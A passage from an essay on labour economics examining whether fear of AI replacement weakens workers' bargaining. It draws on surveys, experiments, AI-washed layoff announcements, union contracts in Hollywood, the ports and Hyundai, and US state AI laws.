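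Other companies have cut jobs to pay for AI. The software company Atlassian said in March 2026 that cutting 1,600 jobs would help it "self-fund further investment in AI", according to The Irish Times. Its programmers may have lost their jobs because of AI without AI doing any of their work. Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, told the Financial Times that he had seen no compelling evidence that these firms were automating much. He said many of the announcements were meant to impress investors.

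If so, the announcements did not reliably impress investors. The Financial Times found that a company's shares rose the next day after fewer than half of the AI-related job cuts announced in the previous year, about what one would expect by chance. Over the following 30 trading days, the companies did almost 10 per cent worse than the Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares. The announcements may not have caused this, because many of the companies were software firms whose shares had already fallen on fears of competition from AI. Executives may still have hoped that the announcements would raise their share prices. But the finding makes AI washing look less profitable, and companies that keep doing it may be mistaken about what investors want or may have other reasons.

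AI does seem to have replaced workers in some job cuts. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told the Financial Times that company boards were increasingly ordering managers to automate large parts of customer service, citing Salesforce's removal of 4,000 support jobs in September 2025 as an example. The savings are attractive because companies treat customer service as a cost and employ many people in it. Luka thought Salesforce's announcement about engineers looked like an excuse, but the company may have been right about its support staff.

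Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, doubted the big lay-off announcements but thought AI was helping companies manage with less hiring. This matches what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll records, where the gap for young workers came mostly from jobs that firms did not fill.

Executives predict much smaller job cuts when researchers ask them privately. In a working paper published in February 2026 and cited by The Irish Times, executives in the United States and Europe expected AI to reduce their headcount by 0.7 per cent over three years. That average can conceal large cuts planned at a few companies, but workers who rely on headlines would get a much more alarming impression. Workers can't easily find out which estimate applies to their own employer, and the bargaining models suggest that this ignorance allows a bluff to work.

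### Who hears the announcement

A company that blames AI for job cuts may have only its shareholders in mind, but it cannot keep its staff from finding out. Jassy addressed both groups at once. *Andy Jassy is the perfect Amazon CEO for the looming gen-AI cost-cutting* (Del Rey, 2025) reports that Amazon also published his email on its corporate blog. Investors who doubt such a statement can sell their shares, but employees have fewer ways to protect themselves if it is true. The judges had this inequality in mind when they wrote about the disinterested ear.

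Managers hear the announcements too, and they decide whom to hire. In November 2025, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, recruited about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain and randomly assigned each to watch one of three two-minute videos. One summarised evidence that AI displaces workers, another summarised evidence that it makes them more productive, and the third, for comparison, gave neutral facts about AI companies. The managers then answered questions about their AI and staffing plans for the following year.

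The managers who watched the video on displacement planned to employ fewer people than the comparison group. The difference was 0.2 standard deviations, so about 58 per cent of them were below the comparison group's average, instead of 50 per cent. Most of the effect came from American managers, although the difference between the countries was no longer statistically significant after Merritt and colleagues allowed for the managers' circumstances. The video on productivity had no effect on average, probably because over 70 per cent of the managers already had a favourable view of AI.

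The same displacement video reduced managers' plans to adopt AI and their willingness to argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. This runs against the critics' account, on which one might expect managers to want AI more once they learn it can replace their staff. The managers also pulled back from staff, but they did not become more willing to argue for lay-offs or less willing to argue for hiring, which suggests caution more than a wish to use AI against their teams.

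Even so, their caution could weaken workers. If managers who read about displacement leave posts unfilled, people like Maria will have fewer jobs to apply for and worse outside options, even though nobody has threatened them or bought any software. In Leduc and Liu's model, by contrast, firms that can automate advertise more jobs. The managers in the experiment may have responded differently because the video had made AI itself less attractive to them.

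The experiment measured the intentions of managers who take surveys online, a few minutes after they watched a video. Nobody knows whether the managers went on to hire fewer people, and a competitor's real announcement may affect them more or less strongly than a video. Merritt and colleagues asked about headcount, not pay, so the experiment can't show whether managers who have just heard that AI displaces workers will offer lower pay.

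### AI in pay talks

There is little evidence that employers bring up AI when they negotiate pay. The clearest case is the Hollywood studios' plan for cheaper "rewriting" of AI scripts. Jassy's and Dorsey's statements were about how many people their companies would need. Oracle cut 21,000 jobs in 2026, and a strategist whom The Irish Times calls Lindsay said that the company had "encouraged – pressured" staff to use AI and that they had been training their own replacement. She does not mention pay. Oracle did not respond to the newspaper, and Lindsay is in a legal dispute with the company.

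Plant-closing threats give a rough idea of how often employers might use forecasts about AI as threats in negotiations. Bronfenbrenner (1997), in *We'll Close! Plant Closings, Plant-Closing Threats, Union Organizing and NAFTA*, found that employers threatened closure in 50 per cent of union elections between 1993 and 1995, and in a further 18 per cent of campaigns while the union was negotiating its first contract. No comparable count seems to exist for AI. To produce one, researchers would have to ask union negotiators what employers told them about AI and compare the settlements, as Bronfenbrenner asked organisers about closure threats and compared the votes.

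Even such a survey would miss most American workers, who have no union to negotiate for them. If Maria privately asks her manager for a rise and drops the subject when he mentions the new software, there will probably be no record that she asked.

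## How workers respond to the fear of replacement

Premise 3 of the discipline argument is that workers believe machines can replace them and therefore ask for less and object to less. But workers may not believe this, and those who do have choices other than giving in. To learn how people like Maria respond, researchers can ask them what they plan to do, or give some of them alarming news and compare them with others.

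A worker who expects a machine to take her job could accept lower pay, work harder or stop complaining, all of which suit her employer. She could also refuse to show anyone how she does the job, which would make the machine harder to build, or she could join a union, retrain or leave. Critics of AGI write mostly about lower pay and silence, but experiments have found clearer signs that workers withhold knowledge and become interested in unions.

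### How many workers are afraid

Bracha, Hagler and Tang (2026) surveyed about 1,300 American heads of household in December 2024 and again a year later for *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study. The share of workers who worried about losing their own job to AI rose from 5 per cent to just over 10. A broader measure, which adds people who feared lower wages and those considering other work because they could not adapt to AI, rose from about 11 per cent to 18. Worry rose in nearly every industry, age group and level of education. No respondent with a doctorate was worried about job loss in 2024, but 14 per cent were a year later, though that figure is rough because a survey of this size includes few people with doctorates.

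Older surveys produced higher figures because they asked different questions. Bracha and colleagues counted only people who chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of worry. For *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (2023), Golin and Rauh asked 4,284 American workers in March and April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, how likely it was, from 0 to 100 per cent, that automation, robots or AI would cost them their job within ten years. The average answer was 35 per cent, and 38 per cent put the chance above one half. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2022) found that in early 2019 more than a quarter of workers in the United States and Germany were already concerned that technology would make them unemployed within five years.

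Far more workers in the Boston survey expected AI to cut jobs in their industry than worried about their own job. Sixty per cent expected it to bring lay-offs or a smaller workforce. In trade, manufacturing and transport, 65 per cent expected this, but only 3 per cent were worried about their own job.

Workers' fear for their industry may matter more for discipline than fear for their own jobs. If Shapiro and Stiglitz are right, the workers who are easiest to discipline should be those who think their own job is safe for now but their industry is shrinking. At least about half of the workers in the survey were in that position. But some of them also expected AI to create jobs, which would make dismissal less frightening. In business services, 54 per cent thought it would create new positions.

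### Asking for less

Bracha and colleagues also asked whether AI had made people more productive and whether it had made them more likely to ask for a pay rise in the next twelve months. They then estimated how the answers were related among workers with some exposure to AI, controlling for income, region, industry, age, education and gender.

| "Since the introduction of AI, I feel more productive at work" | Share of these workers | Worried about losing their job to AI | Facing new, unmanageable expectations | Likelier to ask for a rise |
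|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 47% | 6.4% | 2% | between 1.9% and 6.4% |
| Neutral | 21% | 21.2% | 19% | 3.1% |
| Strongly agree | 6% | 6.1% | 9% | 14% |

The neutral group was the most frightened and rarely planned to ask for more, as premise 3 predicts. Bracha and colleagues suggest that these people use AI without getting much out of it, feel they are falling behind, and doubt they have any power to negotiate.

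These figures are correlations, however, and could have several causes. Confident people may both get more from a new tool and ask for more money, whatever they think about being replaced. Having a manager who likes her may make a worker feel more productive, safer and bolder. The controls account for neither possibility. The most optimistic group is also small. Even in a full round of 1,300 people, 6 per cent would be 78 people, and 14 per cent of those would be 11.

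The table also gives a reason to doubt that fear explains who asks for a rise. People who strongly disagreed that AI had made them more productive were about as calm as the most productive group, but they were no keener on asking than frightened people were. The people keener to ask were those who had a productivity gain to point to. The question also counted people whom AI had made likelier to ask, so the results can't identify anyone who, like Maria, had been about to ask and decided against it.

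A small part of an experiment in *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) comes closer to testing whether a threat of replacement lowers what people ask for. The researchers recruited 1,039 full-time American workers through Prolific, a paid-survey website, and asked each what payment they would want for a further 100-minute survey, whose results would train an AI to answer surveys as that person would. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a reminder that the researchers might use other people's data instead if the price was too high.

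Some participants had earlier watched a video about AI learning from workers' data. Without a one-sentence reminder that they were replaceable, they asked for $13 (25 per cent) more than the others, and with it they asked for $4 (10 per cent) more. These figures imply that people who had not seen the video wanted about $52 without the reminder and $40 with it, while people who had seen it wanted about $65 and $44. The reminder thus seems to have lowered the amount people asked for by roughly a quarter among those who had not seen the video and a third among those who had.

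This is suggestive at best. I have had to work backwards from rounded figures, and the $13 difference was not statistically significant.

The reminder also referred to competition from another person selling the same data, whereas the critics have a machine in mind. Even so, people apparently lowered their price without the researchers replacing anyone.

People also say they would take a large pay cut for a job less likely to be automated. Cattaneo, Gschwendt and Wolter (2024), in *How Scary Is the Risk of Automation?*, ran a discrete-choice experiment with almost 6,000 people, which infers the trade-offs people would make from their choices between options that differ in several ways. Participants would accept a pay cut of almost 20 per cent of the median annual wage to work in an occupation whose risk of automation was 10 percentage points lower. Men, younger people, the better educated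 and those more willing to take risks would give up less.

These workers accept lower pay in exchange for a safer job, which is different from accepting lower pay in a job that remains at risk. Employers of wagon drivers had to pay more because the job was expected to disappear. By the same logic, an employer who could convincingly promise not to automate could pay less, and so profit from a fear that someone else created.

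The size of the sacrifice is hard to take literally. Somebody who gave up a fifth of their pay for ten years would lose two years' wages. If that lowered their chance of losing the job in that time by ten percentage points, it would be worthwhile only if losing the job cost at least twenty years' wages. Four years after losing their jobs in 1982, the Pennsylvania workers had annual losses equal to about a quarter of their old pay. Participants in Cullen and colleagues' study would give up much less when asked about their own workplace. Asked about rules that would restrict how employers use work data to build AI, or let workers sell the data, 69 per cent of those who had seen the video would take no pay cut to get a rule they liked.

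### Higher demands and fewer moves

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York regularly asks Americans for their reservation wage, the lowest pay they would accept in a new job. In July 2024 the average was $81,147, up from $78,645 a year earlier, while the survey's measure of expected job loss had risen from 3.9 per cent to a record 4.4 per cent (Carrier Management, 2024). If fear made workers ask for less, the reservation wage should have fallen. Royle (2024), in *Workers won't accept less than $81,000 for a new role right now*, concluded that workers were anxious because executives were threatening to replace them with AI, but would not lower their demands. The connection with AI was Royle's own, and people also had reasons unrelated to AI to fear for their jobs.

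The reservation wage has kept rising. Its earlier peak was $81,822, in March 2024, according to Liberty Street Economics' *An Update on the Reservation Wages in the SCE Labor Market Survey* (2024). The New York Fed's *SCE Labor Market Survey* shows that the average had reached a new high of $84,762 by March 2026. In September, Michelle's *American Workers Want At Least Two $88K To Take A New Job* (2026) put the sum that workers wanted at $88,000 or more.

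The high reservation wage is weaker evidence of defiance than it looks. Between July 2024 and March 2026 it rose by about 2.6 per cent a year, probably no faster than prices. More importantly, most people who answer the question already have a job, so their reservation wage is the pay it would take to make them leave. Someone who thinks new recruits are laid off first will want much higher pay before leaving a familiar job. A high reservation wage may therefore be a sign of fear.

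Other answers from the survey fit that reading. Royle reports that the share of people who had recently looked for a job fell from nearly 30 per cent in July 2024 to 22.5 per cent in March 2026. People put their chance of moving to a new employer at 9.7 per cent, the lowest since 2021, even though satisfaction with pay was at its lowest since the series began in 2014. CBS News' *How lower-paid workers are getting their biggest pay raise in years* (2026) describes some workers as "job-hugging" because of AI, while others get stronger wage growth by switching jobs. The job-hugging matches the fall in job changes that Azar and colleagues found in exposed occupations.

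Workers who stay in their jobs lose their best means of getting a rise, and they also stop finding out what other employers pay. Jäger and colleagues showed that people in low-paying firms already underestimated wages elsewhere. Fear of AI could prolong that mistake, because workers who don't apply for other jobs get no offers that would correct it.

The pay people demand is also a poor guide to what they earn. Inflation-adjusted pay for newly hired American workers has stagnated since 2022 and averaged $25.18 an hour in July 2026, according to the Upjohn Institute's *New Hires Quality Index declines in July* (2026). That is about $52,000 a year for full-time work, far below the average reservation wage, though new hires include many young and low-paid people.

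In July 2026, American households thought job loss was more likely than they had a month earlier, but they were somewhat more hopeful about finding work, according to the New York Fed's *Short-Term Inflation Expectations Tick Down; Household Finance Expectations Improve* (2026). A better chance of finding another job would improve the bargaining position of someone like Maria.

### Working harder

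A laboratory experiment with 900 people, nearly all university students, tested whether the threat of being replaced by a robot makes people work harder. Participants earned money in two stages by counting letters in a text and adding numbers. In most sessions, a "robot" could replace a participant in the second stage, and the participant could then earn nothing more. The robot was a score that the experimenters drew at random from a set that was, on average, better than people's own scores. In some sessions, participants whose robot outscored them had a 90 per cent chance of being replaced. In others, a fellow participant acting as manager decided whether to replace them.

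Participants produced the same output in the first stage whether or not a robot could replace them, even though everyone knew the rules from the beginning and anyone who feared replacement had a reason to work harder. Output also stayed the same when the experimenters promised everyone a small basic income or taxed managers for choosing a robot. Participants whose managers kept them on, although the robot was better, did not work harder in return in the second stage.

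The experimenters suggested that people who strongly dislike risk might barely change their effort. A simpler possibility is that students racing to count letters were already working about as fast as they could. The group that faced no robot had only 60 members, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. Participants also typically earned about 12 euros in total, and the threat of losing half of that is much less serious than the threat of losing a salary.

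Working harder also did not reliably protect workers. Managers replaced workers who had outperformed the robot about 15 per cent of the time, and up to 30 per cent of the time when there was no basic income or tax, even though this cost the managers money. A worker who expects such decisions has less to gain from trying harder. In ordinary workplaces, some people may work harder because their employers demand it, even if they do not fear replacement. Such demands explain why 19 per cent of the neutral group in the Boston survey reported unmanageable expectations.

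### Silence and withheld knowledge

Workers' silence is hard to study because unspoken complaints leave no record. One experiment did find people tolerating worse treatment, but for a reason unrelated to fear. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 382 people carried out production tasks in the video game Minecraft under a human manager, an AI manager or a mixture of the two. The AI gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40 per cent, yet workers were no less motivated and felt no less fairly treated.

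Dong and colleagues traced this to emotion. People reacted less strongly to a poor rating from an AI than to one from a person, so they never built up the anger that usually restrains a stingy boss. The AI in this experiment was the boss, and nobody faced replacement by it. The discipline argument depends on workers being frightened, but these workers hardly reacted. For that argument, the finding is mainly a warning that staff who quietly accept low pay under AI managers may not be doing so out of fear of replacement.

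Cullen and colleagues' main experiment concerned a kind of silence among workers that employers would not want. Modern offices record calls, screens and messages, and firms can train AI on the recordings. The researchers showed every participant a two-minute video of AI handling customers, filing expenses and making slides. For a randomly chosen group, the video added that AI can learn such skills from recordings of people at work. Comparing the groups therefore shows how people who already know that AI can do such tasks respond when they learn that their own work may train it.

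Those who learned this were more reluctant to record a demonstration of their skills, write down how they do their job or accept more monitoring. Withholding was 35 per cent higher on an index that combined these answers with willingness to hand over work-related messages and AI prompts from personal accounts. Most participants had something to withhold, as more than 80 per cent reported knowing things about dealing with clients or managing projects that their employer had not written down.

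The effect was much smaller when the researchers made a real request, asking permission to use that day's survey answers to train an AI. People who had learned about the recordings were only 3 per cent less willing to agree, a difference of marginal statistical significance. Plans to work more slowly or evade monitoring rose by 19 per cent, but this could have been chance.

Cullen and colleagues' model shows why a worker might hide some of what she does. Suppose she produces 100 a day and gets half of whatever she adds beyond what the firm could do without her. With no AI, she earns 50. If the firm records everything she does and trains an AI that can produce 40 by itself, her wage next year falls to 30. If she hides enough to keep the AI at 20, she earns 40. Like Leduc and Liu, Cullen and colleagues assume that the machine improves what the firm could do without the worker.

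Once a worker's colleagues have taught the AI most of what it needs, hiding her own methods takes effort and protects little of her wage, so she may as well cooperate. If everybody hides what they know, though, the firm loses output now and gets a poor AI later. In some versions of the model, both the workers and the firm end up worse off than if AI had never been available. Fear in this case makes workers less useful to their employer, an effect that the critics' account leaves out.

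### Retraining and joining a union

The strongest evidence of how fear itself affects workers comes from an experiment in Golin and Rauh's survey. After people had estimated their own risk of losing their job to automation, the researchers showed about half of them, chosen at random, an average estimate for their occupation. They told some that the figure came from expert economists at Oxford and others that it came from people in similar jobs, but both groups saw the average of workers' guesses from a 2020 survey. The figure contained no new information about machines, so the experiment tested the effect of an automation narrative almost by itself.

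People who saw a risk 50 to 100 percentage points higher than their own estimate became 9.3 points more likely to say that they would join or stay in a union. Those who had underestimated the risk by less became 2.8 points more likely, and seeing a lower risk than expected made no difference. People who had greatly underestimated the risk also wanted average income tax to be 4 points higher and a universal basic income to be about twice as large. Golin and Rauh could treat these as effects of the information because people were randomly assigned to see the figures.

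The same news did not make people more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation. But among people who had seen no figures, the most frightened were much more likely to plan both. Golin and Rauh's comparison shows that such a correlation can be misleading. People already considering a new career may be more alert to the risks of their current one. The link between AI and pay demands in the Boston survey could be just as misleading.

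Arntz and colleagues surveyed 5,147 workers and job seekers in the United States and Germany, and tried to reassure a randomly chosen group by telling them about research that found no overall loss of jobs from robots. The group's concern about rising unemployment fell by 0.15 standard deviations, but their plans to train or change occupation did not shift in any clear direction. Jäger and colleagues changed people's plans by telling them what similar workers earned. Workers can cite that figure when they negotiate pay, but a finding about robots and total employment doesn't give them anything specific to ask for.

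The union result fits premise 3 least well, because people who expect a machine to replace them and then want a union are objecting more. But the result has weaknesses. When Golin and Rauh combined union membership, retraining and changing occupation into a single measure, the news had no significant effect on it. The bad news also made people somewhat more likely to say that they would not vote, so fear does not simply make people more active. And people can say yes to a union in a survey without risk, whereas those who try to start one may hear the kind of warning that Bronfenbrenner's organisers described.

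## Collective bargaining and law on AI at work

People who try to start a union may lose their jobs for it, but members of an established union risk much less by objecting. If premise 3 also holds for them, we would expect them to ask for less as the threat of automation grows. Since 2023, unions of screenwriters, actors, dockworkers and car workers have all bargained over machines that could do at least part of their members' work. All of them made demands, though some won far more than others. These unions are not a representative sample, since a union that drops its demands rarely makes the news.

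### Writers and actors in Hollywood

ChatGPT came out a few months before the Writers Guild of America, the American screenwriters' union, began renegotiating its contract with the studios. Henerson (2026) writes in the union's magazine that AI was a factor in the strike that followed, at a time when studios were piling more work onto fewer writers. The strike lasted 148 days, according to an article on Rutgers University's website.

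The Writers Guild's 2023 contract restricts studios' use of AI but does not ban it. According to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*, studios have to disclose any AI material they give a writer and can't force writers to use AI tools. Studios may still generate first drafts with AI, but doing so does not lower the writer's fee, which defeated their plan to pay a cheaper "rewriting" rate.

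The 2026 renewal was much calmer, and Fortune (2026) reported a tentative deal after roughly three weeks of talks. The new contract keeps the 2023 protections until May 2030 and adds one on the sale of scripts as training data. According to the memorandum of agreement published by the Writers Guild of America (2026), a studio that licenses scripts for AI training must notify the union and, on request, meet to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". The studios refused the union's demand for payment to its members, according to Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026). The duty to notify applies only when an unaffiliated company pays the studio for scripts to train a commercial system that the public can use. A studio that trained its own system, or gave the scripts to a sister company, would owe the union no notice under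 this clause.

The contract also sets a higher minimum fee for a "page-one rewrite", in which a writer replaces all or nearly all of an existing script. This minimum, $57,500 for a high-budget film, applies only if the writer's own contract uses the term "page-one rewrite", so a studio can avoid it by hiring the writer for an ordinary rewrite.

Most of the writers' minimum rates rise by 1.5 per cent in the first year of the new contract and 3 per cent in each of the next three. The 2023 contract began with a rise of 5 per cent. The smaller first-year rise could be a sign of workers asking for less under threat, but the Writers Guild of America explains it differently in its summary. Fewer jobs and rising medical costs had strained the union's health fund, so the union made the fund a priority and secured at least $321 million in extra contributions, $280 million of it new money from the companies.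 In the summary, the union attributes the loss of jobs to a contraction of the industry and does not mention AI as a cause.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also went on strike in 2023, for 118 days. It won rules requiring an actor's consent for many uses of a digital replica, a computer-generated copy of the actor. In 2026 it concentrated on "synthetics", AI-generated characters that look human but are not recognisable as any real person. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) reports that producers accepted "a principle strongly favoring human performances". They also agreed that they do not intend to give a human role to a synthetic unless the synthetic brings "significant additional value" to the film compared with what they could do with a digital replica of a real actor.

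"Do not intend" is weaker than a promise, and an arbitrator may have to decide whether a lower budget counts as value to the film. The provision on damages is stronger. If a producer breaks these commitments, the union can seek more than the fee a human actor would have earned. If damages were capped at that fee, a producer could ignore the rule and pay no more than it would have paid an actor.

The agreement also bars studios from using an actor's replica during a strike if the use requires the actor's consent and the actor could refuse to work. This removes much of the threat posed by a machine that can work through a dispute. The restriction covers replicas of real actors, though, and the summary does not extend it to synthetics.

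Neither union went on strike in 2026. Dalton (2026) reported in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* that a walkout by actors never looked likely and that only about 19 per cent of eligible members voted on the deal. According to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), 91.42 per cent of those who voted approved it. The studios proposed a four-year contract instead of the usual three-year one because they wanted stability, and the union says it agreed only after the studios made the extra year worthwhile. The 2023 strikes were probably still helping the unions three years later, because they had shown the studios what a dispute could cost.

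### Dockworkers on the US East Coast

Dockworkers in the International Longshoremen's Association, which covers the US East and Gulf coasts, won more. They went on strike on 1 October 2024 over pay and automation. After three days, the port employers offered a pay rise of about 62 per cent over six years, and the union suspended the strike while the two sides negotiated over automation. The union wanted to ban fully automated equipment and restrict semi-automated equipment, such as cranes that stack containers largely by themselves.

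In December Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly backed the union's position on automation. The union and employers reached an agreement in January 2025, and members ratified it the next month by an overwhelming majority. The contract runs until 2030 and bars full automation. Employers may introduce semi-automated equipment, but they must provide jobs for dockworkers along with it.

The dockworkers' leverage came from their position in the supply chain. A textile mill can move to Mexico, as many of the employers in Bronfenbrenner's surveys threatened to do, but the port of New York can't. With every major port on the coast shut, shipping companies had few other places to unload. Automated cranes were a good long-run option for the employers, but they would have taken years to install, so they could not replace anybody during the strike.

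### Humanoid robots at Hyundai

In January 2026 the South Korean carmaker Hyundai displayed Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, and announced that it would use such robots in its factories. The company's union responded that "not a single robot" could enter a workplace without its agreement (The Korea Times, 2026). *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026) reports that by June the union was demanding "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI". It also wanted a bonus equal to 30 per cent of the previous year's net profit. More than 86 per cent of its roughly 40,000 members voted to strike.

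In wage talks, Hyundai's managers played down the threat to jobs, although Premise 2 would suggest that they'd remind the union that robots were coming. According to Herald Business' *Hyundai Motor's 8th wage talks*, they said that it was too early to predict how AI would affect employment and that existing laws protected workers well enough. The same article reports that the group plans for more than 25,000 robots across Hyundai and its sister company Kia, so the managers presumably had some idea of the effect on jobs. They had good reason to play the robots down, since frightened workers with a strong union were about to go on strike.

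The union stopped work fifteen times, for 60 hours in total, including its first full-day strike in ten years. *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (Yonhap, 2026) cites industry estimates of 55,200 lost vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won ($1.7 billion) in lost sales. *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026) gives Hyundai's own, lower estimate of more than 1 trillion won.

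The union had begun the year by claiming a veto over every robot. It won a rise of 4.1 per cent in basic pay and large bonuses, but little on robots. AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026) reports that the two sides "agreed to discuss matters related to employment" when Hyundai introduces new businesses. Yonhap adds that they agreed to share information on new projects, and that the union accepted that robotics was essential to the company's survival.

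Hyundai also promised to hire 500 production workers by the end of 2028. Analysts cited in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (권 and 황, 2026) saw the deal as a compromise in which the two sides traded the speed of automation for job security. If so, the union's gain was modest, because 500 jobs amount to little more than 1 per cent of its membership and the reported terms do not limit how fast Hyundai may introduce robots.

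Accounts differ on how much the robots had to do with the strike. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (2026) carried a report that called it the first strike over humanoid robots. But 최's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원* (2026) listed the main disputes as pay, bonuses, the retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed workers, and did not mention robots. The settlement, which 61.55 per cent of voters accepted, fits 최's account better.

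Kia's union reached a deal on the same day as Hyundai's, but without striking. 홍 (2026), in *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의…파업·진통 딛고 '맞손'*, gives the terms of both. Basic pay rose by the same amount at both companies, and Kia's cash bonuses add up to the same total as Hyundai's. Kia and its union also signed a separate agreement in which both promised to make the company more competitive and to try to make jobs more secure as a result. Hyundai's strikes therefore seem to have won its workers little that Kia's did not get, although Kia may have offered as much as it did because Hyundai's workers were on strike.

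Hyundai plans to use Atlas first in Georgia, in the United States, from 2028. The Korean union does not represent the workers there, so although it can halt car production in Ulsan, it can't prevent the company from testing the robots in Georgia. If the trial succeeds, managers will enter later negotiations knowing that the robots work.

Robots may also lower workers' pay without replacing them. Hyundai and its union have been discussing monthly salaries to replace the hourly pay the company has used for nearly sixty years, according to Financial News' *Robots Are Taking Our Overtime Pay* (2026). A fixed salary would protect workers who lose overtime to robots. Kwon's *GM Korea union puts brakes on AI adoption, raising productivity concerns* (2026) reports that the union at General Motors' Korean operations demanded a joint say over how the company uses AI.

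### Higher pay and the incentive to automate

A union that wins higher pay also makes the machine more attractive to the firm. In the earlier example, where the worker produces 100 a day and could get 40 elsewhere, the firm could buy the machine worth 30 at any time. Now suppose the firm has to choose between people and machines when it builds the factory, and can't switch later.

Once the firm has built a factory for people, it can no longer choose the machine. A worker who gets three-quarters of the surplus then earns 85, and the firm earns 15. A firm that foresees this will build the robot factory instead and earn 30. If the worker got only a quarter of the surplus, the wage would be 55 and the firm would earn 45, so it would build the factory for people. The strong union loses the jobs even though employing people would have created a surplus of 60 to share. It could save them by promising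 in advance to accept a wage below 70, but only if the firm believed the union would keep its word after the factory was built. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

Giorgio Presidente found that countries whose institutions favour workers use more industrial robots, and that the link is stronger in industries where firms put a lot of money they can't recover into equipment. Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini found that European workplaces with elected employee representatives are also more likely to use robots. The hold-up problem could explain both findings. Another possible explanation for the second is that representatives can negotiate retraining and new shifts, which may make staff more willing to accept a robot and managers more willing to buy one. Both findings rest largely on comparisons between places that differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from them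 which explanation is right.

The dockworkers avoided the dilemma by bargaining over pay and machines together. A large pay rise would normally have pushed port employers towards automation, but the same contract restricts it. This works only where the employer can't move the work elsewhere. Hyundai's union also tried to bargain over both, but won only on pay.

Robots can weaken unions by reducing their membership, even when unions have not lost a dispute over them. In IZA World of Labor's *Robots, restructuring, and union retreat*, Paolo Agnolin and colleagues describe their study of union membership in 15 Western European countries between 2002 and 2018. They combined survey data on which kinds of workers join unions with population data on how common those workers are in each region and industry. Membership declined significantly in regions more exposed to robots, though the article gives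 no figure for the size of the decline.

Workers in automated industries mostly stayed in their unions, but robots reduced the number of jobs in manufacturing, where unions are strong, while employment grew in shops, hotels and personal care, where they are weak. Organising is difficult in these services because employers tend to be small, staff change often and jobs are insecure. The threat of robots may therefore prompt a union to act, as it did at Hyundai, even though installing them reduces the number of unionised workplaces.

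Organised workers do not fit premise 3 well. They objected to the machines and in some cases won real limits on them, which is consistent with Golin and Rauh's experiment, where some people wanted a union after seeing bad news. But only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union. Maria doesn't, so her nearest substitute for a contract clause is a law.

### Has talk of AGI delayed protective laws?

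Luka argued in June 2025 that talk of AGI had become an excuse for government inaction. Her main example was a clause in the budget bill the US House of Representatives had passed in May, which would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Nearly all legislation on workplace surveillance, algorithmic discrimination and automated dismissal came from the states, so she thought the moratorium would remove existing protections. It would also have kept states from testing rules that the federal government could later copy.

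Luka is persuasive about what the moratorium would have done, but less so about why legislators wanted it. She quotes none of them justifying it by AGI. Its supporters mostly argued that fifty different sets of state rules would slow American companies in their competition with China, an argument that applies equally to ordinary software. Dario Amodei, whose forecast about white-collar jobs opened her article, had opposed the moratorium in the New York Times five days earlier, arguing that AI was advancing too quickly for a ten-year freeze. His main concern was safety, not workplace law, and he wanted a federal transparency standard, but he saw rapid progress as a reason to regulate.

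On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Later that year, supporters tried and failed to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill. In a December executive order, Trump directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal state laws, but the prospect of a lawsuit may make legislators hesitate to pass new ones.

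State laws on automated management deal with more immediate matters than AGI. California requires large warehouses to tell workers their quotas, and since 2022 it has banned quotas that leave them no time to use the toilet. Doctorow thinks this is one of the grievances that frightened employees keep to themselves. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and dismissal, and has banned them from using it in ways that discriminate.

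Other state measures stalled. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people, saying it was too broad. Colorado passed a law in 2024 on high-risk AI, including its use in employment decisions, then postponed its effective date. Businesses in both states had complained about the burden of complying, and those complaints explain the setbacks better than any forecast about AGI does.

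Alarm about AI and jobs has also produced bills to protect workers. In November 2025 the senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed a bill requiring large companies to report lay-offs caused by AI to the Department of Labor. Hawley justified the bill with a prediction that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent within five years, the same range that Amodei gave. Sanders's office called for a tax on robots and a 32-hour week with no loss of pay in the report that warned of a new kind of workforce.

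These proposals were not yet law when their sponsors announced them, and introducing a bill is far easier than passing one. Still, they show that a frightening forecast can prompt politicians to act as well as give them an excuse to wait. Hawley and Warner's bill would also have helped with AI washing, because companies would have had to answer for what they reported to the government. Challenger, Gray & Christmas can only count the reasons that employers choose to announce.

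## Strike-breaking machines and competition from unfree workers

Many of the machines that unions have bargained over since 2023, such as Hyundai's humanoid robots, have not yet arrived. Earlier employers often had a substitute already available, either a working machine or workers who could not refuse the work. These cases should favour the discipline argument, because workers have good reason to fear a substitute they can see.

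### The self-acting mule

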